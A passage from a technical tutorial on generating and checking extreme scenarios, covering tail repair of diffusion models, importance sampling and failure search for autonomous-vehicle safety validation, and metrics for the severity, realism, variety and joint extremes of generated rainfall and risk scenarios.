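In October 2026 the same team proposed Radial Tail Repair, which leaves a trained diffusion model as it is and rescales its most extreme samples. In Cherkaoui and colleagues' experiments, the program used 5,000 real samples and 5,000 generated ones. It first looked for a threshold u above which size and direction seem independent in both sets. It then fitted a Pareto law to the sizes above u in each set, and moved each generated sample beyond u to the size that is equally rare in the real data:

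new size = u × (p_real/p_gen)^(ξ_real) × (r/u)^(ξ_real/ξ_gen).

Here r is the sample's original size, p_real and p_gen are the shares of real and generated samples above u, and ξ_real and ξ_gen are the two fitted tail indices. Suppose u is 100, the two shares are equal, and the tail index is 0.5 in the real data but 0.25 in the generated data. A generated sample of size 200 is larger than 15 in 16 of the generated samples above u. In the real data, a sample must have size 400 to rank that high, so the program doubles every value in the generated sample. The program phases in the correction between u and 1.25u, and the correction only makes samples larger.

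On the artificial data, the ordinary diffusion models had been reasonably accurate only up to about the 1 − 10⁻⁴ quantile, and the repair recovered much of the missing tail. It also brought the rainfall models closer to the real data, though the records allowed a test only up to the 1-in-1,000 level. For wildfires, it sometimes produced too many very large fires because the Pareto law didn't quite fit.

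If the repair works, the generator's tail probability q moves close to τ, which makes rejection sampling practical at more severe levels. The repair also takes far less computing than retraining, since engineers only have to fit two curves and multiply some samples.

The repair can't fix wrong directions, because Cherkaoui and colleagues prove that the repaired samples keep the generator's own mix of directions. If a model always places its heaviest rain north of the river, the repaired storms will be larger but still miss the south. If it never produces hurricanes, the repair will enlarge its thunderstorms but won't add hurricanes. A repaired model can therefore have the right distribution of total rainfall and still give the wrong chance of two rivers flooding together, so that chance needs a separate check.

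### Choosing a method

The choice depends first on how heavy the tail is. A Pareto law will exaggerate the extremes if the data have a natural maximum or ξ is close to zero, and it can do so even when the tail is slightly heavy. In the very wet city with ξ = 0.1, the 100-year rainfall is 324 mm. Hill's estimator, applied to an unlimited number of days above 100 mm, would give a tail index of about 0.18. The resulting Pareto law would put the 100-year rainfall near 400 mm, an amount that actually occurs about once in 500 years. This happens because a GPD approaches a pure Pareto law only at much higher levels. SS-GEN and Radial Tail Repair both use Hill's estimator, so for rainfall the engineers would probably do better to draw the size from a fitted GPD and use a generator only for the pattern.

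The Pareto methods are better suited to very heavy tails, such as those of wildfire sizes or some financial losses. If the scenario is a single number, a fitted GPD can generate it without a neural network. For a few variables, a Pareto GAN is reasonable, especially if their tail indices differ. For more variables, with evidence that the mix of directions is stable, SS-GEN is more attractive because it handles joint extremes explicitly.

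The length of the record limits all of these methods, and the number of extreme days matters more than the total. The engineers' archive has about 128 days in its wettest 5 percent, enough for a rough estimate of the tail index but too few to teach a generator the range of possible storm patterns. The engineers could lower the threshold, at the risk of including days unlike the extremes, or pool storms from similar cities. Training a diffusion model with heavy-tailed noise from scratch seems unlikely to work well with so little data, since Cherkaoui and colleagues' heavy-tailed models struggled in 150 dimensions even with 20,000 or more records.

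If the engineers can't retrain the model, perhaps because it came from a weather agency, Radial Tail Repair is the natural choice. The published procedure uses at least 300 real samples above its threshold, which is about 12 percent of their days, so they should confirm that size and direction are independent at a threshold that low. If they can retrain, they should first find out what is wrong with the model's extremes. If the patterns look right but large storms are too rare, rescaling takes less work than retraining and may be enough. If the patterns are wrong, only better training data or a different model will help.

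## Steering generation toward one system's failures

So far, the city's engineers have generated extreme storms first and then checked which ones overwhelm the defences. They can also search for failures directly, by running the water model on each generated storm and using the result to decide what to generate next. This could find floods caused by moderate rain on saturated ground, but, as with any response measure, the engineers have to repeat the search if they raise the levee.

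This kind of testing needs a robustness score ρ(x), which measures how close the system under test came to failing in scenario x. The score could be the gap between the top of a levee and the highest water level, or the minimum separation between two cars during a run. The system fails when the score reaches zero. A score guides a search much better than a pass-or-fail result because it distinguishes a run in which two cars passed 1 metre apart from a safer one in which they passed 20 metres apart.

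If p(x) is the probability density of scenario x in the world, the failure distribution is

p(x | failure) = p(x)/P_f when ρ(x) ≤ 0, and zero otherwise,

where P_f is the overall probability of failure. It contains every scenario that makes the system fail, in its natural proportion. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation*, list three tasks for testers: finding any failure at all (falsification), finding the most likely failure, and estimating P_f.

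### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes failures common on purpose and then corrects for it. The tester draws N scenarios from a sampler with density q(x), runs the system on each, and calculates

estimate of P_f = (1/N) × the sum of p(x)/q(x) over the runs that fail.

The ratio p(x)/q(x) is the importance weight. A failure that the sampler produces 1,000 times too often counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is right on average, provided that the sampler can produce every scenario that makes the system fail.

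Suppose a scenario is a single number Z drawn from a standard bell curve, and the system fails when Z is above 5. The probability of failure is about 2.9 in 10 million. Plain sampling needs about 100 failures for a relative standard error of 10 percent, or about 350 million draws.

Now suppose the tester draws from a bell curve of the same width centred at 5, so that about half the draws fail. The weight of a draw z is exp(12.5 − 5z), which is 3.7 in a million at z = 5 and 2.5 in 100 million at z = 6. The squared relative error of a single draw is

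e²⁵ × P(Z > 10)/P(Z > 5)² − 1 ≈ 5.7,

and averaging N draws divides it by N. A relative error of 10 percent therefore takes 5.7/0.01, or about 570 draws, roughly 600,000 times fewer than plain sampling.

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses importance sampling to measure rare errors by language models. According to the paper, the ideal sampler is the failure distribution itself. Every draw would then be a failure with a weight of exactly P_f, the failure probability, so one draw would be enough to measure it. But the tester would have to know P_f to calculate that weight, so practical methods can only approximate this sampler.

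### When the weights fail

A poor approximation can be worse than plain sampling. Suppose a car's software causes two kinds of crash, one when another car cuts in and one when another car runs a red light, and each has a probability of one in a million per trip. A sampler produces the cut-in crash in half of its runs and the red-light crash in one run in 10,000. Each cut-in crash then has a weight of 0.000002 and each red-light crash a weight of 0.01, which is 5,000 times larger.

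In 1,000 runs, there is a 90 percent chance that no red-light crash appears. The estimate is then about one in a million, half the true figure, and most repetitions of the test would give about the same result. A single red-light crash would add 10 in a million, raising the estimate to more than five times the true figure. The method is still right on average, but almost no individual estimate is close.

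A common safeguard is to draw a fixed share λ of the scenarios from p. Both *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* and *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) use such a mixture. The combined density is then at least λp(x), so no weight can exceed 1/λ. With λ = 0.1, the tester never needs more than about ten times as many runs as plain sampling, even with a bad sampler. The safeguard wouldn't help with the red-light crashes, because their weight of 0.01 is already far below the limit of 10.

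The weights also require formulas for both densities, which a GAN doesn't provide. To find q(x) for a map, the engineers would need to find all the latent noise that produces that map and work out how much the network stretches or squeezes the space around it, but the network isn't built to run backwards. If it turns 200 noise inputs into 4,096 cells, its maps also lie on a thin surface within the space of possible maps, so they have no ordinary density over that space. The density p(x) of real rainfall maps is no easier to write down.

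The engineers can avoid both problems by leaving the GAN unchanged and steering its input noise toward failures. The weight is then the noise's density under the original bell curve divided by its density under the sampler, both of which they know. But the result is the failure probability under the GAN, so it includes any errors in the GAN's tail. In many driving tests, the tester specifies the probabilities of sensor errors or other drivers' moves, so p is known from the start.

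### Approaching failure in stages

*Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023) describes the cross-entropy method as learning the best importance-sampling distribution step by step. The tester starts with a simple distribution, usually a bell curve, draws a batch of scenarios from it and runs the system on them. The tester then keeps the scenarios that came closest to failure, say the worst tenth, fits a new distribution to them using importance weights, and repeats the process. In the example with Z, the centre of the distribution would move from 0 to about 1.75 after one round and finish near 5.2, the average of all values above 5.

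Working in stages helps because a one-in-a-million failure can be reached through six successive steps, each with a one-in-ten chance. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) lists several other alternatives to plain sampling, including subset sampling, which also moves toward the failure region gradually. The cross-entropy method can have trouble when a system fails in several different ways, because the bell curve it samples from has only one peak.

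In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025) replaced the bell curve with a diffusion model. In their simulation, the car under test enters a four-way intersection from the south while another car arrives from any of the four roads. The car under test can only speed up or slow down along its path, and it relies on a noisy sensor for the other car's position and velocity. For any given starting positions and speeds, the diffusion model generates the sensor's errors, which are four numbers at each of 23 moments.

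Training goes as follows:

1. Draw starting positions and ordinary sensor errors, simulate the crossings, and record the minimum separation in each. Train the model on these runs, with the separation as a label.
2. Set a cutoff at the separation below which the closest 10 percent of runs fell.
3. Ask the model for errors that should produce separations between zero and the cutoff. Simulate them, record the separations they actually produce, and add them to the stored runs.
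4. Reset the cutoff to the closest 10 percent of the new runs, and train the model on every stored run below it.
5. Repeat the last two steps until the cutoff reaches zero or stops changing, then ask for a separation of zero.

This resembles ExGAN's distribution shifting, but the simulator measures every generated run, so a run can't enter the training set with a wrong label. The team can also simulate as many new runs as it has time for, whereas ExGAN's rainfall archive is fixed.

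Wang and colleagues also ran plain simulations on a computer cluster for three weeks to find out what the real failures looked like. They had set the sensor noise high enough to produce a reasonable number of failures, so the rates apply to the simulation and not to a real car. The last two columns show the share of generated samples that caused a crash.

| Other car comes from | Plain simulations | Crashes found | Runs per crash | Diffusion model | Cross-entropy method |
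|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 707,200,000 | 1,028 | 688,000 | 21.34% | 0% |
| West | 50,000,000 | 1,083 | 46,200 | 0.94% | 0.69% |
| East | 11,000,000 | 1,017 | 10,800 | 1.60% | 1.38% |
| North | 2,500,000 | 1,892 | 1,320 | 0.48% | 1.30% |

In the south, a crash that plain simulation produced once in 688,000 runs came up in about one diffusion sample in five, while the cross-entropy method never found it. The real crashes there were scattered with no main cluster, so a single bell curve represents them badly.

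The cross-entropy method did better in the north, where it crashed the car 2.7 times as often as the diffusion model did. Wang and colleagues also measured density, which is higher when samples fall where real failures are common, and coverage, which is roughly the share of real failures with a generated one nearby.

| Other car comes from | Density, diffusion | Density, cross-entropy | Coverage, diffusion | Coverage, cross-entropy |
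|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 0.90 | no crashes | 0.80 | no crashes |
| West | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| East | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| North | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.48 |

In the north, the cross-entropy method got its higher crash rate by concentrating on a few kinds of crash. It produced too many crashes of a kind that is rare in the plain simulations and too few of other kinds that are common. The diffusion model was slower but covered nearly twice as much. In the west, even the diffusion model covered only 43 percent of the real failures, so a team that treated its samples as a complete list would miss more than half.

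The diffusion model may not have been worth training for the north. It took 90 hours to train on one graphics card and reduced the number of runs needed per crash only from about 1,320 to 208. If every plain simulation took the same time, the cluster found all 1,892 northern crashes in under two hours. For the south, the model took 16 hours to train and made crashes about 147,000 times more common.

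The density and coverage scores compare the cars' paths, not the sensor errors that caused them, so two crashes can look alike even if one needed much less likely errors. The training algorithm draws from the assumed sensor noise only in the first round and doesn't weight later runs by their probability, so it could drift toward errors that reliably cause crashes but rarely occur. The samples also have no importance weights, so they don't give an estimate of the crash rate.

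The same team followed up with *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (Wang, Schlichting and Kochenderfer, 2025). They first tried to train one model for all four roads, but northern crashes, which are about 500 times as common as southern ones, soon dominated the training data, and the model overlooked the others. They therefore trained a separate model for each road, then used a GAN-style discriminator to help compress each model from 1,000 denoising steps to one.

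Compressing the models cut the time for 1,000 samples from 25 seconds to 0.28 seconds and raised the crash rate for every road. But coverage also fell for every road, dropping from 0.90 to 0.20 in the north. A team that looked only at crash rate would have considered the compressed models an improvement. Their samples were still useful for planning. When the car used them to avoid likely collisions, it crashed 11 times in 130,000 simulated crossings, compared with 29 for the original controller.

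### Exponential tilting

Instead of fitting a new curve, a tester can reweight an existing distribution by a score S(x) that should be higher for scenarios closer to failure. The exponentially tilted distribution is

p_β(x) = p(x) exp(βS(x))/C,

where β sets the strength of the tilt and C makes the probabilities add up to one. For a standard bell curve with S(z) = z, a tilt of β = 5 gives exactly the bell curve centred at 5 from the earlier example. Of all the distributions with at least the same average score, the tilted one is closest to p as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the two densities.

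*Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DIFFTILT)* (Khandait, Biswas and colleagues, July 2026) applied this to a diffusion model. DiffTilt first trains the model on pairs of inputs and the traces they produce. For a car's transmission, the input is the throttle and brake signals over 50 seconds, and the trace is the resulting speed, engine speed and gear.

They argue that generating the input and trace together avoids multiplying two small probabilities. Suppose one input in 1,000 puts a system in a dangerous state, and one trace in 100 from that state ends in failure. A conditional sampler picks an input and then draws a trace at its natural frequency, so without guidance it needs about 1,000 × 100 = 100,000 draws per failure. Even if it learned to pick only dangerous inputs, at most one draw in 100 would end in failure. Tilting the joint distribution of inputs and traces toward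 failure can make both the dangerous input and the failing trace more common.

This advantage disappears when the input fully determines the trace, as in the benchmark systems. Khandait and colleagues prove that tilting the pair is then equivalent to tilting the input alone. The predicted traces are still useful because they show how a small change in the input might raise the score, which a black-box simulator can't. DiffTilt sends only the input to the simulator, so every failure it reports occurs in simulation, even if the predicted trace was wrong.

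Tilting makes failures more common only if they tend to score higher. Let M_F be the average of exp(βS) over failures and M_N its average over all other runs. The share of failures after tilting is

P_f M_F/(P_f M_F + (1 − P_f) M_N),

which is larger than P_f exactly when M_F is larger than M_N. If P_f is one in 1,000 and every failure scores 1 while every other run scores 0, a tilt of β = 10 raises the share of failures to 96 percent. If failures and other runs have the same scores, nothing changes, and if failures score lower, tilting makes them rarer. The score doesn't have to separate the two groups perfectly. It is enough that, at every level, failures are at least as likely as other runs to score above it, with a difference somewhere.

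DiffTilt learns this score during the search. It simulates a small first batch, trains a network to predict robustness, and uses the network's gradient to guide the denoising of new candidates. It then simulates one of them, retrains the network, and repeats until the system fails or the budget runs out.

Khandait and colleagues compared DiffTilt with FReaK, a leading method that fits a simpler model of the system and uses optimisation to search it. In each test, the methods have to make a system break a stated rule. The table shows selected results for DiffTilt with 4,000 training pairs and a first batch of 16. The averages cover only successful searches.

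| Test | FReaK, successes in 10 | FReaK, average runs | DiffTilt, successes in 10 | DiffTilt, average runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission: engine speed | 10 | 2.1 | 10 | 10.6 |
| Transmission: first gear | 10 | 8.7 | 0 | none |
| Five cars: gap rule CC4 | 10 | 176.7 | 3 | 25.3 |
| Five cars: gap rule CCx | 10 | 110.5 | 10 | 18.1 |
| Tractor-trailer: strict target | 1 | 133 | 10 | 30.9 |
| Tractor-trailer: wide parking | 10 | 26.8 | 10 | 56.3 |

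FReaK found violations of all ten transmission rules every time, while DiffTilt never found violations of three of them. Two of those three concern gears. Because gears change in whole steps, many different inputs get the same score and the gradient gives no direction, as expected from the theory.

DiffTilt appears more efficient than FReaK on the harder rules for five cars driving in a line, but the comparison favors DiffTilt. Each of its searches had to stop after 46 runs, and its average of 25.3 leaves out the seven it abandoned. FReaK's results came from a competition in which it averaged 176.7 runs on CC4. The counts also exclude DiffTilt's 4,000 training pairs. If each pair took one simulator run, DiffTilt would have to test about 100 rules like these six before it saved as many runs as its training used.

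The tractor-trailer results are the most favourable, with DiffTilt succeeding every time in all six settings. But the rule being tested is that the vehicle never reaches its goal, so a "failure" is a successful parking manoeuvre. DiffTilt could also use a detailed penalty for missing the goal, which FReaK can't represent. This is good evidence that DiffTilt can find rare behaviour when it has an informative score, but each search stopped at the first success, so the variety of the results wasn't tested. Setting the tilt strength β above 100 consistently made the results worse, and Khandait and colleagues warn that strong tilting can magnify the diffusion model's errors.

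### Estimating a crash rate

The diffusion model for the intersection and DiffTilt both find failures without estimating their probability. Some work on driving software estimates crash rates by changing how other cars behave and weighting the results. In 2023, Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues introduced dense reinforcement learning, which trains simulated cars by trial and error to challenge the car under test. Michigan Engineering (2023) explains that the team trained the networks only on safety-critical data, leaving out the uneventful driving that makes up most of a trip. According to NSF's *Researchers leverage AI to accelerate driverless vehicle testing*, the approach can cut test miles by several orders of magnitude while keeping the results unbiased.

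Concentrating on critical moments also limits how much the weights vary. The weight of a whole trip is the product of the ratios p/q for every move that the other cars make. A move that the sampler leaves alone has a ratio of exactly 1, so only altered moves affect the weight. If a sampler altered 1,000 moves and each ratio was between 0.99 and 1.01, the product could be anywhere from 0.00004 to 21,000.

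In a successor from October 2026, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues calculate a criticality for each nearby car at every moment. For each move the car could make, they multiply the natural probability of the move by the chance that it leads to a crash, and add up the results. A sudden cut-in with a natural probability of one in 1,000 and a 20 percent chance of a crash would contribute 0.0002. The simulator makes dangerous moves more likely for the most critical car and leaves the other cars' probabilities unchanged. If it raised the probability of that cut-in to one in 10, a crash after the cut-in would have a weight of 0.01.

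Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, used this to test Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. From about 3,500 simulated trips, they estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the rate for human drivers. They also found faults that nobody had written a test for. In one small roundabout, the software got stuck after replanning its path around a car edging in, but only when the two cars were in a specific relative position. The developers fixed the fault after the team reported it. *TeraSim* (2025), which describes the simulator, presents such discoveries as a main advantage over fixed lists of scenarios.

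A system that crashes once every 332 miles is an easy test of the method, because plain simulation would produce 100 crashes in about 33,000 miles. Importance sampling would matter most for software as safe as a human driver, which would take about 33 million miles to produce as many crashes.

The estimate also depends on how realistic the simulated traffic is. The simulated human drivers crash 2.93 times per million miles, close to the real rate of 3.00, but this is weak evidence of realism because the team adjusted the drivers' error rates to match real crash statistics. The team also gave the software the true positions of other cars instead of making it detect them, so the result leaves out perception failures.

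The simulator treats the software under test as a black box, so it chooses critical moments by estimating the chance of a crash with a model of a human driver. It therefore does little to increase the frequency of situations that human drivers handle safely but the software mishandles, and such failures may appear only about as often as in ordinary traffic.

### Searching hard or staying close to reality

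Adversarial search looks for any scenario that makes the system fail, without requiring scenarios to match the real distribution. It can use optimisation, trajectory planning or reinforcement learning, and is often the quickest way to find a first failure. But *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that such searches tend to converge on a single failure, such as the most severe one, and miss others.

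That failure may also be very unlikely. Suppose a car's distance sensor has independent, normally distributed errors, and the car crashes either when three readings in a row are too high by more than four standard deviations, or when twelve in a row are too high by more than one. The first has a probability of about one in 31 trillion, and the second about one in 4 billion. A search that looks for the shortest path to a crash could easily find the first, although the second is about 8,000 times more likely.

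Adaptive Stress Testing reduces this problem by using reinforcement learning with a reward that includes the scenario's probability, so it looks for the most likely failure. It still tends to return one kind of failure, and the most likely scenario may not represent the greatest risk. If one kind of crash has a probability of one in a million and 1,000 other kinds each have a probability of one in 100 million, the other kinds together are ten times as likely.

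Testers can also limit the search to plausible scenarios. Liu and colleagues took 11,701 cut-ins from recorded traffic and graded each possible test by how hard the car would have to brake. They excluded tests that required harder braking than any human driver in the data had managed, much as the European Commission excludes cut-ins that leave too little time to stop. This removes crashes that no driver could avoid, but the remaining scenarios can still be extremely rare.

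Staying close to the real distribution can also reveal failures in ordinary conditions. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which more than 90 percent of crashes involving automated vehicles happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. A search for ever stranger situations could miss the faults behind such crashes. It may be sensible to run new software in ordinary simulated traffic first, fix the frequent failures, and turn to importance sampling once failures become too rare to count.

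But these methods rely on p, which may be wrong about the scenarios that matter. The one-in-4-billion figure for the twelve small errors assumes that each reading is independent. If a smeared lens makes every reading slightly too high, all twelve errors happen together. An adversarial search could find this crash, while a sampler based on p would almost never produce it. Before testers dismiss a failure as too unlikely, they should ask the sensor's engineers whether a single fault could cause all the errors.

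## Checking that the scenarios are extreme, realistic and varied

Before anyone relies on a set of generated storms, a reviewer should compare them with real days that were not used to train the generator. If the city's engineers train it on seven years of rainfall and keep the next four for testing, the reviewer has 1,461 such days. It is better to set aside whole years than random days, because a storm can last several days. If its first day is in the training data and its second is in the test data, a generator that has memorised the first will look good on the second. Cherkaoui and colleagues split hourly rainfall at random when they tested Radial Tail Repair, so neighbouring hours of the same storm may have been in both the training and test data.

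### Severity

The simplest check is whether the maps are as severe as the engineers requested. The reviewer can request 100 maps at each of several severities, calculate E(x) for every map and examine the errors at each severity separately. The spread of the errors matters as well as their average. In the very wet city with ξ = 0.1, maps requested at 324 mm might average exactly that but range from 200 mm, which occurs about once in three years, to 450 mm, which occurs less than once in 1,000 years.

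If the generator is supposed to produce storms at their natural rate, the reviewer can also compare how often real and generated days exceed the same level. Suppose 15 of the 1,461 test days (1.03 percent) exceed it. With so few, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.57 to 1.69 percent. If only 40 of 10,000 generated maps exceed the level, the generator almost certainly produces too few extremes. If 80 do, the rate is within the plausible range, and there isn't enough test data to tell whether it is too low. If extreme days come in clusters, the uncertainty is even larger, and the reviewer should count storms instead of days.

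Estimating a rate to within a factor of two takes roughly eight observed events, which means about 22 years of data for a 1-in-1,000 day and about 800 years for the 100-year level. For events too rare to check against the record, the reviewer can only check whether the generator agrees with the fitted generalized Pareto distribution (GPD), which may itself be wrong. A scenario with the right total rainfall can also have an unrealistic spatial pattern, for example if the generator only scaled up a map of an ordinary day.

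### Realism

The usual score for realism is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which Bhatia and colleagues used for their rainfall maps. A trained image network first turns every map into a list of numbers called features, which describe things like edges and textures. The tester then calculates the average features m and the covariance matrix C, which records how the features vary together, for the real set (r) and the generated set (g). The score is

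FID = |m_r − m_g|² + tr(C_r + C_g − 2(C_r C_g)^½),

where tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. With a single feature, this is just the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations.

Rare storms have little effect on either. Suppose the only feature is a measure of wetness. On 999 of every 1,000 real days, wetness follows a standard bell curve. The other day has a hurricane, and wetness follows a bell curve of the same width centred on 10. Generator A never produces hurricanes but is otherwise perfect. Generator B produces ordinary days and hurricanes in the right proportions but makes every value 0.05 too high, a difference nobody would notice.

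| | A: no hurricanes | B: slightly too wet |
|---|---|---|
| FID, all maps | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| FID, wettest 0.1 percent of maps | 44.5 | 0.0025 |
| Share of maps above the 1-in-100 level | 0.90% | 1.13% |
| Share of maps above the 1-in-1,000 level | under 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 |

The overall score rates the two generators as equally good, although A is useless for testing the city against hurricanes.

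Cherkaoui and colleagues had a similar problem with another overall score, maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the similarity of samples within each set with the similarity of samples between the sets. On one artificial dataset, their repair greatly improved the tail but made this score worse. On rainfall, the tail also improved greatly, but the score hardly changed. They calculated the rainfall score from at most 512 samples, which would include an average of only about 0.5 values per city above the 1-in-1,000 level.

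The reviewer should therefore calculate FID on extremes alone, using test days and generated maps above the same level. Matching their severities first helps the score reflect the patterns of rain rather than the amounts. With about 70 extreme test days, the score will be noisy and tend to be too high. As a baseline, the reviewer can split the real extremes in half and score one half against the other, then score an equally large batch of generated maps against one of the halves. If the two scores are similar, the reviewer has found no fault, but with 35 maps in each half, a fault could easily go unnoticed. FID also compares only averages and covariances, so two sets can score zero even if their distributions have different shapes.

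Reviewers can use physical rules to find faults that a score misses, and they can apply them to a single scenario without any real extremes to compare it with. Rainfall can't be negative, and a storm can't drop more water than the air can supply. A car travelling at 20 metres per second should move 2 metres between frames a tenth of a second apart. If it stops from that speed in half a second, it is decelerating at about four times the acceleration of gravity, which no ordinary car can do. In a financial scenario, a bank's assets have to equal its liabilities plus its equity. Reviewers should be careful with rules based on past records, such as a maximum daily rainfall, because these would reject the unprecedented storms that the engineers need. A scenario can also obey every rule and still be one that would never happen.

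Experts may notice faults that nobody thought to write a rule for. The reviewer can show a meteorologist 40 maps, tossing a coin each time to choose between a real extreme day and a generated one of similar severity, and ask which it is. Someone who is guessing will get 20 right on average, and 26 or more only about 4 percent of the time. But 40 maps make a weak test, because a meteorologist who can tell the difference 60 percent of the time will still get fewer than 26 right in about two reviews out of three. The experts' reasons are often more useful than their scores, since engineers can fix a specific fault, such as rain that stops abruptly at the coast. However, few experts have seen many 100-year storms, and they may mistake an unfamiliar storm for an unrealistic one. They also can't judge from individual maps whether the set contains each kind of storm in the right proportion.

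### Variety

For their crashes at an intersection, Wang and colleagues used two scores, density and coverage, which they credit to a 2020 paper by Naeem and colleagues. Both start by drawing a sphere around each real sample, just large enough to reach its k-th nearest real neighbour. With N real samples and M generated ones,

density = (number of times a generated sample falls inside a sphere)/(kM),

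coverage = (number of spheres with at least one generated sample inside)/N.

A generated sample that falls inside three spheres counts three times toward density. If the generator matches the real data, density is about 1. Unlike coverage, which is at most 1, density can go higher if the generated samples are concentrated where real ones are most common.

If half of 100 real extreme storms pass north of the river and half pass south, a generator that makes perfect northern storms and no southern ones will have a density of about 1 and a coverage of about 0.5. The diffusion model for the intersection had much the same problem with cars from the west.

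Coverage depends heavily on how many samples the tester generates. Suppose a generator produces hurricanes at a tenth of the right rate. It will cover about 38 percent of the real hurricanes with k = 5 and equal numbers of real and generated samples, compared with 97 percent for a perfect generator. If the tester generates ten times as many samples, the faulty generator will also cover about 97 percent. Reviewers should therefore use equal numbers, and count each known kind of storm separately if they care about proportions.

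Both scores also depend on how the tester measures distance. If the distance is the difference in rainfall summed over all cells, moving a storm a few cells east can make it look like a completely different storm. Comparing the storms' features, or the water levels they cause, usually makes more sense.

A generator that copies the training data can do well on both scores if the real extremes in the test set resemble those in training. To check for copying, the reviewer finds the training map closest to each generated extreme and records the distance, then does the same for each test extreme. If the generated maps are typically much closer to the training data than the test maps are, the generator is probably copying. The reviewer can also catch copies that the generator has scaled up by dividing each map by its total rainfall before comparing, and copies it has moved by trying small shifts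 in position.

The generated storms may also be near-copies of one another. The reviewer can estimate how many different storms the generator produces by treating repeats like shared birthdays in the birthday problem, where 23 people are enough for an even chance that two share a birthday. If half of all batches of 20 maps contain a near-identical pair, the generator is effectively producing only about 290 equally likely storms, however many maps the engineers request.

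### Tail accuracy

Cherkaoui and colleagues measure the tail itself with a score called tail coverage error (TCE). For each variable, such as the rainfall in one city, the tester finds the level that a share p of the real samples exceed, and then the share of generated samples that exceed it. The score is

TCE(p) = average over all variables of |ln(generated share/real share)|.

A TCE of zero is perfect, 0.69 means that the generator is typically wrong by a factor of two, and 2.3 means a factor of ten.

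Calculating TCE at several values of p is important because the ranking of two generators can change with p. In the hurricane example, generator A has a TCE of 0.10 at the 1-in-100 level and B has 0.12, so A looks slightly better. At the 1-in-1,000 level, A's TCE is about 12 and B's is almost zero, so B is much better. Cherkaoui and colleagues use 21 levels, starting at 1 in 10 and stopping while they still have enough real data to compare with. For rainfall, they had 65,000 samples and stopped at 1 in 1,000, which leaves about 65 exceedances per city. With 1,461 test days, the city's engineers would have to stop at about 1 in 22 to have that many exceedances. Cherkaoui and colleagues also calculate the TCE between two halves of the real data as a baseline.

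Because TCE uses absolute values, it doesn't show whether extremes are too common or too rare, so the reviewer should also look at the signed ratios. Very high scores need care too. Cherkaoui and colleagues add 10⁻¹² to both shares to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. At the 1-in-1,000 level, a generator with no exceedances in 10,000 samples therefore scores 20.7, while one with a single exceedance scores 2.3, although a difference of one exceedance could be luck.

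A good TCE also doesn't prove that the generator has learned anything about extremes, since heavy-tailed noise alone can produce one, as it did for t-EDM. TCE measures one variable at a time, so it can't show whether the right variables become extreme together.

### Extremes that happen together

Suppose two risk factors, such as the losses on two kinds of loan, each exceed a large value x with probability 1/x². One generator makes the factors independent, and another makes them always equal. Both reproduce each factor's distribution perfectly, so if one generator has a TCE of zero, the other does too. The table shows how the two generators differ at x = 100.

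| Event | Independent | Always equal |
|---|---|---|
| The first factor exceeds 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| At least one exceeds 100 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Their sum exceeds 100 | about 1 in 4,800 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Both exceed 100 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10,000 |

If a bank fails when the sum of two losses is too large, its estimated probability of failure would be wrong by about a factor of two. If it fails only when both losses are large, the estimate would be wrong by a factor of 10,000, and the error keeps growing as the losses become more severe.

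Gupta and Deo work out exactly what a generator has to preserve to avoid such errors. Let Z stand for all the risk factors together, let s = 1/ξ, and let A be any set of outcomes that stays away from zero. For heavy-tailed data of the kind they study,

tˢ × P(Z/t is in A)

settles down to a fixed number, ν(A), as t grows. The function ν is the limiting tail measure. It records both how quickly large values become rare and which factors are large together. If A is the set in which both factors exceed 1, then for the independent factors the expression is t² × 1/t⁴, which shrinks to zero, while for the equal ones it is t² × 1/t², which is always 1. (These are the two extreme cases. The theorem itself covers the ones in between, where every mix of large factors keeps some probability far into the tail.)

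Gupta and Deo prove that if a generator has the right ν, its probability that several losses all exceed a level u, divided by the true probability, approaches 1 as u rises, for every combination of losses in a broad class. They also prove that if ν is wrong, the ratio fails to approach 1 for at least one combination in that class. The class includes losses that eventually grow in proportion to the shock, and Gupta and Deo show that this covers some models in which banks default on one another or depress prices by rushing to sell the same assets. It doesn't cover a loss that an insurance contract caps at a fixed amount.

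Checking every pair of factors isn't enough either, as Gupta and Deo's two systems with three losses showed, and the error can be much larger than it was there. Suppose a region has three rivers. In one version, each pair floods together, without the third, in one year in 1,000, and there are no other floods. In another, all three flood together in one year in 1,000, and each also floods alone in one year in 1,000. In both versions, each river floods once in 500 years and each pair once in 1,000 years. But a relief plan that can handle only two floods at a time would work in the first version and fail once in 1,000 years in the second, when all three rivers flood.

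The reviewer can take the real and generated cases with the largest total losses and compare how the loss is divided. Gupta and Deo count how many parts of the system bear more than a chosen share of the total, such as a quarter. Multiplying every loss by the same number doesn't change this count, so it tests which losses are large together, not how large they are. The reviewer can also compare concentration, the sum of the squared shares, which is 0.5 if two banks split a loss equally and 0.82 if one of them bears 90 percent. These comparisons are rough when there are few real extremes. For example, if one river exceeds its 1-in-50 level on 29 test days and the other does too on about half of those days, the standard error of that fraction is 9 percentage points.

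The theorem describes the limit as events become rarer, so a generator with the right ν can still be wrong at the 1-in-100 level. For rainfall with ξ close to zero, the theorem may not apply, but the reviewer still has to check whether the two rivers flood together as often as they should.

### Reverse stress testing

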